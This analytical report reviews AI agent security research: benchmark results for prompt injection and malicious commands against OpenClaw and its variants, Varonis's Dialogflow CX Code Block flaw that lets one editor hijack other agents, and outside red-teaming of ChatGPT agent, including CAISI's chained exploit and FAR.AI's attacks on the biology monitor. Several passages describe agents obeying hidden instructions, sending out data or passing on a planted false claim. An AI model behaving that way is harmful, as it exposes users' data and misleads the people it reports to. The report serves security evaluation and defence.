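OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that users complained when the maintainers tightened limits on which files the agent could reach, but that looser limits risked security incidents. Shea-Blymyer, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), doubts that fixing vulnerabilities can resolve this tradeoff, because the access that makes such an agent useful also makes it dangerous.

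OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August 2026. According to TechSpot, it keeps credentials out of the chat history, shows where a plugin comes from before installation, and cancels a one-time approval if the approved automation changes its behaviour. The last change addresses the kind of mistake that the 360 institute found with approved scripts. Sandboxing is still off by default. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, adds that the new store for secrets does not encrypt them on disk.

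In September the project announced the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. The auditors used AI tools to search for flaws and had human experts review the results. They confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were rated High, 16 Medium and six Low, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The maintainers included the fixes in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. The audit found no Critical vulnerabilities, which is encouraging because the April study had counted seven in the gateway alone, although those findings came from many more researchers over several months.

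According to the auditors, the vulnerabilities arose because OpenClaw sometimes used several internal names for the same thing, or checked one resource and then acted on another. Permissions did not always carry through a multi-step request, and a running agent could keep access after it was revoked. The maintainers had fixed earlier errors of this kind one at a time, but the errors came back. This supports the Texas A&M researchers' argument that OpenClaw needs one policy check covering the whole path from the model's request to the command.

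The audit was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme in which engineers check findings before passing them to maintainers. This spares maintainers the flood of false reports that Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) attributes to the latest AI models. OpenAI also employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw, so the audit was less independent than the work of Cyera or the Texas A&M group. In November, Perry's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026) still called the software a major security challenge for companies. Steinberger advises companies to turn sandboxing on and to use separate agents and credentials for groups that do not trust each other.

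## How OpenClaw and its variants behave under attack

Even with every published flaw fixed, OpenClaw still relies on a language model to decide which commands to run. Two research groups in China published tests of those decisions in March and April 2026. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 attacks on OpenClaw and five commercial products derived from it. Between 16% and 55% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the product. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran 47 attacks on OpenClaw with six models. The models stopped between 17% and 83% of the attacks, depending on the model.

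Wang's group, from Xidian University and the telecoms company China Unicom, concludes that an agent's security depends on its model and its framework together. This is probably right, but most of their comparisons change both at once. Later benchmarks that change one at a time give better evidence.

### The products and the 205 cases

Zhipu AI's AutoClaw is a desktop version of OpenClaw, and Tencent's QClaw lets people control their computers through WeChat. Moonshot AI's KimiClaw, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Volcano Engine's ArkClaw are cloud services, although KimiClaw can also connect to a copy of OpenClaw on the user's machine.

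The 13 categories of attack follow the stages of an intrusion in MITRE ATT&CK. In reconnaissance and discovery, an attacker learns about the system and its network. Credential access means stealing passwords and keys, privilege escalation means gaining higher permissions, lateral movement means spreading to other machines, and exfiltration means sending data out. Most of Wang and colleagues' examples are direct requests to run a command. A few hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as comments in code it has to review.

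The percentages in the paper come from small numbers of cases. This table gives the number of successful attacks:

| Product and model | Reconnaissance and discovery (43 cases) | Credential access (14) | Privilege escalation (10) | Lateral movement (12) | Exfiltration (15) | All categories (205) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | 26 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | 26 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 50 |
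| KimiClaw, Kimi K2.5 | 34 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 84 |
| QClaw, Claude Sonnet 4 | 38 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 113 |
| AutoClaw, GLM-4.6V | 35 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 102 |
| ArkClaw, model not named | 29 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 61 |
| MaxClaw, model not named | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33 |

Reconnaissance and discovery each succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. Credential access succeeded against QClaw in 12 of 14 cases (85.71%), and privilege escalation succeeded against AutoClaw in seven of ten (70%), only two more cases than against QClaw. If the 14 credential cases were a random sample of such attacks, QClaw's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%. The totals are more informative and clearly separate QClaw and AutoClaw from OpenClaw and MaxClaw, but they don't establish an order within either pair.

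### What counted as a successful attack

Wang and colleagues don't say what counted as success or who judged it. They mention more than 1,200 rounds of interaction. Testing six products on 205 cases each would take 1,230 rounds, so each case probably ran once per product.

The examples suggest that an attack often counted as successful if the agent just ran the command. In one successful privilege escalation attack, AutoClaw listed the current account's permissions and the programs on the machine, which gave nobody any new permissions. In another attack, AutoClaw listed folders and subfolders, which was classed as damage to the system because it could use up resources. KimiClaw failed a test on evading detection because it created a hidden folder with restricted access.

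The high rates in reconnaissance and discovery should be read with the same caution. They include cases such as showing the machine's network address and listing its running services, which people routinely do to troubleshoot a connection. Wang and colleagues point out that an intruder would do the same, but an agent that always refused would be of little use to an administrator. Without these two categories, the attack success rate falls from 20% to 9% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, and from 55% to 46% for QClaw. QClaw's results are still worrying with these cases excluded, but most of the successful attacks on OpenClaw were doubtful cases like these.

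The paper also claims that an agent is much riskier than its underlying model used alone, but its results cannot support this because it reports no test of a model alone. Such a test would also need to define what counts as a successful attack on a model without tools, since that model can write a harmful command but cannot run it.

Wang and colleagues also argue that early failures grow into later ones as an attack moves from the agent's input to its planning, tools and output. However, they scored these stages by regrouping the results of the 13 categories and did not record where in the agent each attack succeeded. One of the regrouped figures is also wrong. They call tool execution the only stage that QClaw protects well, reporting that only 17 of 84 attacks succeeded there, but the category results add up to 47. MaxClaw's figure for this stage is 17 of 84, so someone may have copied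 it into the wrong table.

### OpenClaw and KimiClaw with the same model

The fairest comparison between two products in the study is between OpenClaw and KimiClaw when both use Kimi K2.5. In lateral movement, one of 12 attacks succeeded on OpenClaw (8.33%) and eight of 12 on KimiClaw (66.67%). If the two were equally vulnerable, a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in 100. That overstates the evidence a little, because lateral movement has the widest gap of the 13 categories. But across all categories, 84 attacks succeeded on KimiClaw and 50 on OpenClaw, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

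KimiClaw did better than OpenClaw in two categories. Two credential attacks succeeded on KimiClaw, compared with four on OpenClaw. None of the 15 exfiltration attacks succeeded on KimiClaw, while three did on OpenClaw. One possible reason is a filter on the Kimi website that rejects messages containing certain sensitive terms, such as the location of a system's password file, before they reach the agent.

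Wang and colleagues attribute KimiClaw's worse results elsewhere to the framework, suggesting that it coordinates tools more deeply, carries multi-step tasks further and permits more at runtime. Their description of the product gives little support for the first two explanations. KimiClaw connects the Kimi website to an OpenClaw gateway and adds a web terminal, file transfer and scheduled tasks. The gateway still manages the session and runs the tools, so KimiClaw and OpenClaw appear to share much of the software that plans and acts.

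Differences between the test machines may explain more of the gap between KimiClaw and OpenClaw than the frameworks do. A hosted KimiClaw instance could have had remote-login tools, an administrator account or network access to other machines that the OpenClaw test machine lacked. Moonshot might also have approved more commands in advance, installed a different version of OpenClaw or added its own instructions for the model. The paper doesn't report any of these details. Researchers could test whether the framework matters by running the same cases several times on one machine, with and without KimiClaw, because KimiClaw can connect to a local copy of OpenClaw.

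The other comparisons between products are weaker. The paper's summary table lists no successful credential attacks for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini and 12 for QClaw with Claude Sonnet 4. Some of that difference may come from the model, since changing only OpenClaw's model from GPT-5.4 mini to Kimi K2.5 raised the number from none to four. The operating system also seems to differ for AutoClaw, whose examples are mostly Windows commands, while the other products' examples are mostly Linux commands.

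### Six models and an approval layer

Shan and colleagues, of Shandong University, kept OpenClaw fixed and changed the model. Each of their 47 scenarios allowed up to three turns of conversation, and they tested each one with and without an extra layer that checked every tool call before it ran.

The layer first allows commands on a safe list. It then looks for disguised intent, such as an encoded command, compares the call with known risky patterns, and blocks high-risk tools from running outside a sandbox. Depending on the risk level, it allows the call, refuses it or asks a person to approve it. If nobody answers in time, it refuses the call. The researchers used the strictest setting, which requires approval for anything of medium risk or above.

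| Model | Attacks blocked without the layer | Extra attacks blocked by the layer | Total out of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 4 | 43 |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the layer. Across the six models, 156 attacks succeeded without the layer, and it stopped 18 of them, about one in nine. It helped least where the model was weakest. With DeepSeek V3.2, for example, all three encoded commands ran even with the layer on. Shan and colleagues explain that the layer's patterns don't cover new techniques, and that it checks each call separately, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps.

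The paper reports that the layer improved the result for every model, but its method could not have shown a worse result. It calculated the protected rate by adding the extra blocks to the original ones, so an attack that the model refused in the first run and carried out in the second would not have lowered the rate. The paper leaves tests with human approvers to future work and gives no figures for how many legitimate commands the layer would interrupt, though a person who sees many approval requests may start accepting them without reading.

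The paper's warning about sandbox escape is based on three scenarios, in which the models blocked three of 18 attacks (17%). In the runs without the layer, the testers logged commands that reached outside the working folder but did not block them. One scenario asked the agent to display a standard system file that any user of the machine can normally read. The results show that the models seldom refuse to go outside that folder, but not whether an attacker could break out of OpenClaw's Docker sandbox.

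Both studies tested Kimi K2.5 on OpenClaw, but 24% of attacks succeeded in the test by Wang and colleagues and 72% in the test by Shan and colleagues. This gap of 48 percentage points is larger than the effect of changing from OpenClaw to KimiClaw. The two sets of attacks overlap in style, and both count a rapid series of commands that print "test" as an attack. Different cases, permissions or scoring rules must account for much of the gap, so the two studies' attack success rates cannot be compared directly.

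### Whose instruction is it?

Nearly all of Shan and colleagues' scenarios are orders from the agent's user. Only one is an indirect prompt injection, in which the user asks for a summary of a file that contains hidden instructions to send the machine's settings to an attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max resisted the injection with and without the layer. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 followed the hidden instructions both times, and GPT-5.3 Codex behaved differently in the two runs.

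That scenario counts for one forty-seventh of the score, the same as a user's request to see the machine's network settings, but the two test different abilities. To handle a direct request well, the model has to judge whether the action is harmful and whether this user may ask for it. In the injection, it has to notice that the instruction came from a file rather than from the user. The user never wanted the data sent, so sending it is a failure whatever permissions the user has.

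Whether an agent should comply with a direct request depends on who is asking, as it did for the student's record in Nguyen and Husain's test. OpenClaw's maintainers assume a single trusted user, for whom a refusal to show a key or delete a file may just be an inconvenience. If a company shares one agent among many employees, granting the same request could expose a colleague's data, and on a cloud service it could threaten the provider's network. The person typing may also be an impostor. Some requests, such as breaking into a stranger's server, are wrong no matter who makes them.

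Direct requests are worth testing, but assessments should report those results separately from the results for hidden instructions and state who they assume the user is. A combined score can make a product look unsafe because it lets owners administer their own machines, or safe because it refuses obviously harmful commands, even if it follows instructions in a malicious email.

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested only attacks that outsiders plant in content the agent reads. In each of the 120 cases, the user made ordinary requests during a 64-turn working conversation, and the attacker controlled one skill file, email or web page. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. The researchers ran each case three times and took the majority result. On OpenClaw, the success rate ranged from 40% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% with GPT-5.1. It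 was 61% with Kimi K2.5, a third reported figure for that model on OpenClaw.

Attacks through skill files worked best and those through web pages worst, which suggests that the models trust files in their own workspace more. The wording also mattered. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a web page's instruction to change a record. In another, a page falsely stated that two records did not match, and the agent repeated the claim in a report to a manager. Wei and colleagues base this contrast on three cases, so it is only suggestive. But a tester who counted only forbidden commands would miss the second attack, because the agent's only mistake was to accept the false claim.

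### Changing one thing at a time

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of model and framework most clearly, in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. They ran 406 tasks on every combination of five models and three platforms: OpenClaw; NemoClaw, an NVIDIA version that keeps the gateway and the tools under separate user accounts; and SeClaw, a version with many more defences. Like Wei and colleagues, they assumed an honest user.

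Most of their tasks involve fake passwords and keys with unique markers. After each run, a program searches nine places where the secrets might have leaked, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, stored memory and logs. Other checks look for planted instructions that survive a restart, or for actions that differ from what the user asked. No language model judges the results. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

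| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw lowers the rate by 48 points, and so does keeping GPT-5.4 and moving to SeClaw. Making both changes lowers it hardly any further than making one, so the share of the risk that belongs to the framework depends on which model it runs.

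Some attacks bypass the model. A malicious plugin inside a skill succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whatever the model, because the gateway ran its code directly. It never succeeded on SeClaw, which does not load such plugins. Niu and colleagues point out that much of SeClaw's advantage comes from leaving out features like this, so its users can do less with it. Two of its active defences did little. Its checks on stored memory lowered the success rate of the relevant attacks by one point on average, and its filter for hidden instructions lowered it by six.

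Niu and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.6 gains almost nothing from SeClaw, since its overall rate stays near 21%, but the results differ by type of attack. The rate for attacks through skills fell from 54% on OpenClaw to 18% on SeClaw, while the rate for attacks on stored memory and settings rose from 10% to 32%, and the rate for hidden instructions in documents rose from 17% to 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse against the last two kinds of attack. The researchers blame SeClaw's structured tool calls, because a model may put a real password in a required field when it would have left it out of free text. An operator choosing a platform would need to know which of these attacks is most likely.

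Wei and colleagues also compared frameworks, but their comparison is less clean. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they report attack success rates of 40.0% on OpenClaw, 45.8% on NemoClaw and 48.6% on Nanobot, and attribute the difference to the framework. However, their detailed percentages suggest that they ran all 120 test cases on OpenClaw but only 72 on each of the other two. If the smaller runs left out some professional settings, that alone could shift the averages by several points, because attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in the software-operations setting as in the legal one.

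*AgentHazard* (2026) found a larger framework effect when it ran the same Qwen coding model on Claude Code and OpenClaw. Attacks succeeded 43.0% of the time on Claude Code and 64.1% on OpenClaw. After the first round of interaction, OpenClaw's rate was slightly lower than Claude Code's (30% versus 34%), but by the third round it was much higher (68% versus 45%).

*LITMUS* (2026) repeated its OpenClaw tests on Hermes Agent, with the same models and three runs per case, and found both shared and framework-specific weaknesses. Malicious skills raised the attack success rate on both frameworks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, putting the attack in outside files or web content slightly raised the rate on OpenClaw but lowered it on Hermes. *LITMUS* attributes this to differences in how the frameworks present outside content to the model. A framework's developers could work on this weakness without waiting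 for a better model.

### Tests with newer models

No later study appears to have rerun the 205 cases of Wang and colleagues, and newer models have replaced most of those they tested. *HarnessSafe* (August 2026) comes closest to testing current software. It tests malicious content that persists in what an agent stores, and pairs OpenClaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, though it runs each of its 328 cases only once. On Claude Code, overall scores ranged from 40.1 to 58.7 depending on the model. Changing the framework made less difference for Kimi K3, which scored 43.3 on Kimi Code and 44.5 on Hermes Agent, although Kimi Code has no score for two of the seven kinds of attack. OpenClaw scored 55.4, but this score cannot isolate the framework's effect because the model differs too.

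OpenClaw was still easy to attack in October 2026, according to *AutoRedClaw* (2026). The benchmark separately measures how often attackers succeed at planting malicious content and at triggering it later. Both steps succeeded more than 60% of the time on average against OpenClaw and Nanobot. The rate for Claude Code was lower but still above 20%, and Claude Code lost much more of its ability to do the user's work than OpenClaw did.

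## A permission flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX

Companies that build chatbots on Dialogflow CX, which Google also calls Conversational Agents, set up their agents through a web console, and Google runs the platform on its own servers. Unlike OpenClaw's users, these companies cannot read the platform's code, install fixes themselves or choose the machine it runs on. In July 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw it had found that let someone with permission to edit one agent take control of others in the same Google Cloud project, the unit in which a customer groups cloud resources and decides who may use them. *Rogue Agent* (2026) is Varonis' own account of the flaw.

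### Playbooks and Code Blocks

A Dialogflow developer can write flows, which follow fixed steps, or playbooks, in which a language model follows written instructions. In one of Google's examples, the instructions are to take a customer's order and then call an action that places it. Google added Code Blocks in April 2025 to give developers more control over playbooks, according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes*.

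A Code Block is Python code inside a playbook. Google Cloud's *Code blocks* explains that the model can call some of the block's functions as it would call a tool. Other functions run automatically at set points, such as each time the model is about to choose its next action, and can make the agent take a particular action or give a particular reply. Like Rasa's flows, Code Blocks therefore let a developer take some decisions away from the model.

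To do this, the code needs access to the conversation. Google Cloud's *Code block system library* lists what the code can read, including earlier messages, session data, and the inputs and results of any tools the agent has used.

Google's documentation also says Code Blocks cannot hold objects that persist data or make remote calls directly. Varonis found that the platform did not enforce these limits. Python's built-in library for web requests worked, and code could change files that later runs would use. One of the three libraries Google lists as available, grpcio, is designed for remote calls.

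### From one agent to the others

When an agent reached a Code Block, Dialogflow added the developer's code to setup code and ran both in a container on Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers. Google managed this container, and customers could not see inside it. According to Varonis, all agents that used Code Blocks in the same project shared this environment.

The attacker needed one permission, `dialogflow.playbooks.update`, which allows users to edit playbooks. A customer can grant it for a whole project or for a single agent. Because playbooks can contain Code Blocks, anyone with this permission could also run arbitrary Python code in the shared environment.

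Code in a Code Block could change the environment's files, including the one that prepared and ran every Code Block. Varonis's researchers wrote a Code Block that replaced this file with their own version. Whenever any agent in the project then ran a Code Block, the replacement ran too, with access to that agent's conversation. It could send the conversation to an outside server and make the agent give a reply written by the attacker. In Varonis's example, the agent asks the customer to log in again, and the attacker reads the password in the stolen messages.

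The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so the console looked normal while the altered file kept running. Varonis does not report how long the altered file lasted. Cloud Run normally discards file changes when a container shuts down, so an attacker might have had to alter the file again from time to time.

Google's documentation shows that an agent's editors can, by design, read its conversations and dictate its replies. The flaw let editors do the same to agents they had no right to edit, and it hid what they had done. If a customer had granted edit permission for a whole project, its editors could already change every agent in it, so the flaw mainly helped them avoid detection. Customers who had limited each editor to one agent faced a greater risk.

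An insurer might let an outside agency edit an agent that answers questions about opening hours, while its own staff maintain a claims agent in the same project. If both agents used Code Blocks, someone at the agency could have read customers' conversations about their claims. Code Blocks can call an agent's tools directly, so an attacker might also have been able to look up claims, although Varonis does not report trying this.

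Varonis writes that attackers could take control of "every agent in the same GCP project", but it describes how this would work only for agents that used Code Blocks. The researchers also stayed within their own cloud environment and describe sharing within one project, so their report provides no evidence that one Google customer could reach another's agents.

### Network access and Google's credentials

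Varonis reported two related weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without replacing a file. First, Code Blocks had unrestricted internet access. Some companies protect their agents with VPC Service Controls, a Google Cloud feature that sets a boundary around services to stop data from leaving. The shared environment was outside this boundary, so a Code Block could send data to any server and receive commands from it, even if the agent was inside.

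The second weakness involved the metadata service, the internal address that Unit 42 had used to steal a cloud token from its investment assistant. Varonis obtained an access token the same way, but this one belonged to a service account (an identity used by software) that Google managed, so the customer could not have restricted its permissions. The account's few privileges limited the immediate danger. Varonis warns that the exposure would have become more serious if Google had later given the account more privileges.

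### Who could have carried out the attack

Exploiting the flaw required permission to edit an agent's playbook, which members of the public do not get by sending it messages. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the realistic attackers as a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Their victims would have been members of the public using the chat window. The attack required no prompt injection, so a more resistant model or a filter on customers' messages would not have stopped it.

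Google has fixed at least four other access flaws in Dialogflow CX since early 2025. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists two of them in its database. *CVE-2025-12952* (INCIBE, 2025) involved webhooks, which agents use to call a company's own systems, and *CVE-2026-4764* (INCIBE, 2026) involved importing playbooks. The security company Tenable (2025) found a third flaw in how agents' tools authenticated themselves. Google Cloud lists a fourth in Messenger, the chat window that companies can add to their websites.

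| Where the flaw was | What the attacker needed | What the attacker could gain | Google's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webhooks | Permission to edit webhooks | Project-level access from agent-level access | February 2025 |
| Tools | Permission to edit tools | Use of other cloud services without the usual permission | After a report in June 2025 |
| Messenger | No privileges | A way around authentication in some configurations | Versions released after 20 August 2025 |
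| Playbook import | An account with specific roles | Possible control of the whole project | 15 March 2026 |
| Code Blocks (Rogue Agent) | Permission to edit one agent's playbooks | Conversations and replies of other agents | April to June 2026 |

In the webhook, tool and Code Block cases, permission to edit one part of an agent gave the editor more power than the customer had reason to expect. The Hacker News advises treating permission to edit an agent as permission to run code. This is sound advice for Code Blocks, and the webhook and tool flaws suggest that other editing permissions on the platform also deserve scrutiny.

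An attacker with no existing access could exploit only the Messenger flaw, yet it has a lower severity score than the playbook import flaw. NIST reproduces Google's score of 6.9 out of 10 (Medium) for Messenger, while INCIBE lists 9.4 (Critical) for playbook import. Rogue Agent has no comparable public score. Varonis calls it critical, which is reasonable given the harm it could do but gives little indication of how easily an attacker could get the necessary permission.

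### Seven months to a full fix

Varonis reported the flaw through Google's Vulnerability Reward Program in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the flaw in June, about seven months after the report. Varonis published its findings on 7 July. Neither company has explained what the first fix left unresolved. Customers could not install a fix themselves, and without a public warning they had no reason to stop using Code Blocks in the meantime.

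A Google Cloud spokesperson told Axios that Google had fully mitigated the issue, knew of no customer compromise and required no action from customers (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). But Varonis writes that it and Google both recommend checking past playbook changes for signs of an attack. These statements are consistent if Google meant only that customers had nothing to install. Still, a customer who read only Google's statement would not have known to look for an earlier intrusion.

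Varonis also knew of no exploitation before the fix. Customers had little way to confirm this themselves, because Google's logging service recorded neither the replaced file nor the injected code. Google may have had better records of its own servers, but it did not describe in its statement what it searched.

Customers could still look for the steps an attacker took to prepare. Varonis advises them to look for playbook updates by unusual users, from unfamiliar addresses or at odd times, and to read the error messages from failed requests. It also suggests reviewing every current Code Block, although a careful attacker would have restored the original. The update log is more useful because the attacker had to change a playbook at least once, and restoring it would have left a second entry. But Google Cloud normally leaves logs of this type off until a customer turns them on, so some customers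 may have no record to check.

Google published little about the flaw. eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* (2026) found no separate Google advisory and no CVE number, the identifier used in public vulnerability catalogues. It therefore attributes the details of the attack, including its ability to reach other agents, to Varonis alone. As of early September, Google's Dialogflow release notes had no entry for Rogue Agent, though they listed the Messenger and import flaws.

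Google publishes notices about other flaws that customers need not fix. In September 2026, Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* described one in Application Integration, a hosted service for connecting business software, that let a customer's script run code on shared production servers. Google rated it Critical and gave it a CVE number, even though customers didn't need to act. But a count of Google's advisories would not include Rogue Agent.

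### What a customer's own test could have shown

Testers hired to attack the insurer's claims agent through the chat window would not have found the weakness. The agent might have resisted every prompt injection they tried and every request for other people's records while someone at the agency read its conversations. Auditing the claims agent's instructions, Code Blocks and tools would not have revealed the weakness either, because the insurer had made no mistake in them.

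Testers working during an attack might have seen the agent request a password. But the forced reply would have looked like the model's own output, so they could easily have reported it as a prompt injection or a model failure. The insurer might then have rewritten the agent's instructions without removing the attacker's code.

A customer could have found the flaw by testing the platform with an editor's permissions. Varonis did this in its own cloud environment, starting by using a Code Block to explore the surrounding files. Few companies would include this in a chatbot test, since the target is Google's infrastructure rather than anything they built. A company that found the flaw could have reported it and stopped using Code Blocks, but only Google could repair the environment where they run.

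### Provider and customer

Most of the responsibility for Rogue Agent lies with Google. On a hosted platform like this one, the provider is responsible for the environment in which customers' code runs, including its files, network access, credentials and the isolation between agents. Customers decide who may edit each agent, which agents share a project and what their tools can reach, but to decide well they need to know what each permission allows. Google stated in its documentation that Code Blocks could not make remote calls, so even a customer who read it carefully would have underestimated the risk of letting someone edit a playbook.

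By contrast, customers had to act themselves in a case that Unit 42 found on Vertex AI Agent Engine, another Google platform for agents. According to NCNONLINE's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Identifies Security Risks in Google Cloud Vertex*, agents there received service accounts with overly broad permissions by default, and an attacker could use an agent's credentials to read data elsewhere in the customer's cloud. Google responded by clarifying its documentation, and Unit 42 advised customers to supply their own, more limited accounts. Customers could have discovered the problem by checking what their agents' accounts were allowed to do.

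After Rogue Agent, eWeek recommended limiting who can update playbooks and logging changes to them. Both measures are sensible, but neither would have isolated the agents from each other. Varonis, which sells security monitoring, recommends software that flags unusual behaviour and unsafe settings. Such software could have detected a suspicious playbook update, but it could not have inspected the altered file inside Google's environment. Varonis found that agents shared an environment only within a project, so the insurer could have kept the agency away from its claims agent by putting the two agents in separate projects.

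## Outside testing of ChatGPT agent around its release

OpenAI gave outside testers access to ChatGPT agent before and after releasing it on 17 July 2025. ChatGPT agent is a mode of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user on a remote computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that can operate a visual web browser, run code in a terminal and read from connected services such as Google Drive. Users can also log it in to their own accounts. A flaw in ChatGPT agent could expose real people's email, unlike a flaw in the mock assistants that Lakera and Unit 42 attacked.

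Testers examined whether an outsider could attack the user, for instance by planting instructions on a web page that the agent will read. They also examined whether a user could get the agent's help with a biological weapon. OpenAI, which had decided as a precaution to treat the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, published much more about biological misuse. A good result in one kind of test is no evidence about the other, because a filter for dangerous biology would not detect an agent sending someone's email to a thief.

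| Tester | What it tested | Access | Time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Security of the released agent | Early access, then the released product | July 2025 | Two software flaws and a working attack that used both |
| Several unnamed cybersecurity firms | Prompt injection | Not published | Not published | Details withheld |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Biological safeguards | Internal policies, the monitor's reasoning, models with guardrails removed | May to August 2025 | Seven universal attacks by the release date |
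| FAR.AI, a research non-profit | Biological safeguards | Not published | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| 16 biosafety experts recruited by OpenAI | Biological safeguards | Pre-release web interface | Not published | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's risk thresholds |

CAISI also had early access to prototypes so it could test the biological safeguards with questions OpenAI supplied, but OpenAI reports no separate CAISI results from this testing.

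### CAISI's attack on the released agent

CAISI, part of NIST, used its early access to learn how ChatGPT agent was built and later attacked the public version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the team found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session. The attacker could then have impersonated the user on other websites the user had logged into.

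At first the CAISI team thought nobody could exploit the flaws because the product's other security measures would prevent it. The team then combined the flaws with an indirect prompt injection. This attack got past several of OpenAI's AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. The testers had used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the flaws.

OpenAI has not published what the two flaws were, but in general a software flaw and a prompt injection can each make the other more useful to an attacker. A flaw in a program on the agent's computer may be harmless if only something already running there can trigger it, because an attacker on the internet cannot reach it. An agent that is following the attacker's instructions is already inside and can trigger the flaw for them. The flaw in turn gives the attacker more than the injection alone could, since a hijacked agent is still limited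 by its tools and by the confirmations it has to request.

Conventional security testers might therefore have dismissed the flaws as unexploitable, and testers looking only for prompt injection might have missed them. Several cybersecurity firms had tested the agent beforehand, but OpenAI describes their work as prompt-injection testing, which may be why the flaws were still there at release.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. Customers had nothing to install because OpenAI runs the agent on its own computers, though hosted services are not always repaired this quickly. Google took about seven months to fix Rogue Agent fully. OpenAI most likely broke the attack chain by fixing one of the two flaws and left some risk of injection, since one day is enough to correct a software fault but hardly enough to make a model resist planted instructions. Neither OpenAI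 nor CAISI reports that CAISI repeated the attack after the fix.

OpenAI also does not say how many attempts the 50% success rate is based on. If CAISI made ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Even a 20% rate would be serious for an attack that takes over a user's accounts, because one planted page can reach many users.

### How often the model ignored planted instructions

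OpenAI withheld the details of the firms' prompt-injection attacks to avoid giving future attackers a roadmap. It did publish how often the model disregarded planted instructions in its own tests, alongside results for Operator, the earlier browsing agent, with two different models:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, synthetic examples | 99.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
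| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser, scenarios from red teaming | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent would first have to fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The model did best on the artificial examples and worst where the attacker wanted private data. It failed in a third of cases in the last test, more often than Operator with o3. OpenAI based the second test on scenarios from red teaming, so it can retest each new version against the problems human testers found.

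These percentages describe the model alone. OpenAI added monitors and filters around it, and trained the agent to ask before it buys something or sends an email. When the agent is working in an email or bank account, it pauses if the user stops watching. At launch OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and limited the terminal mostly to downloading images and certain datasets. These last two restrictions reduce what a hijacked agent can reach, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack, which is the kind of defence David C recommends. CAISI tested the whole product, so its 50% cannot be compared directly with the 67%.

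### FAR.AI and the single point of failure

OpenAI's biological safeguards have several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, usable help with dangerous dual-use biology. A fast classifier then checks whether a message, tool call or answer concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model checks whether the content is permitted. OpenAI can also ban users who keep trying to get prohibited help.

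FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking these safeguards and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some layers but not all. It was concerned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasons and uses tools, since an attacker who defeated the monitoring would face few other obstacles. FAR.AI still considered such monitoring better than checking only the final answer, because the monitor can take the model's intent into account. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably.

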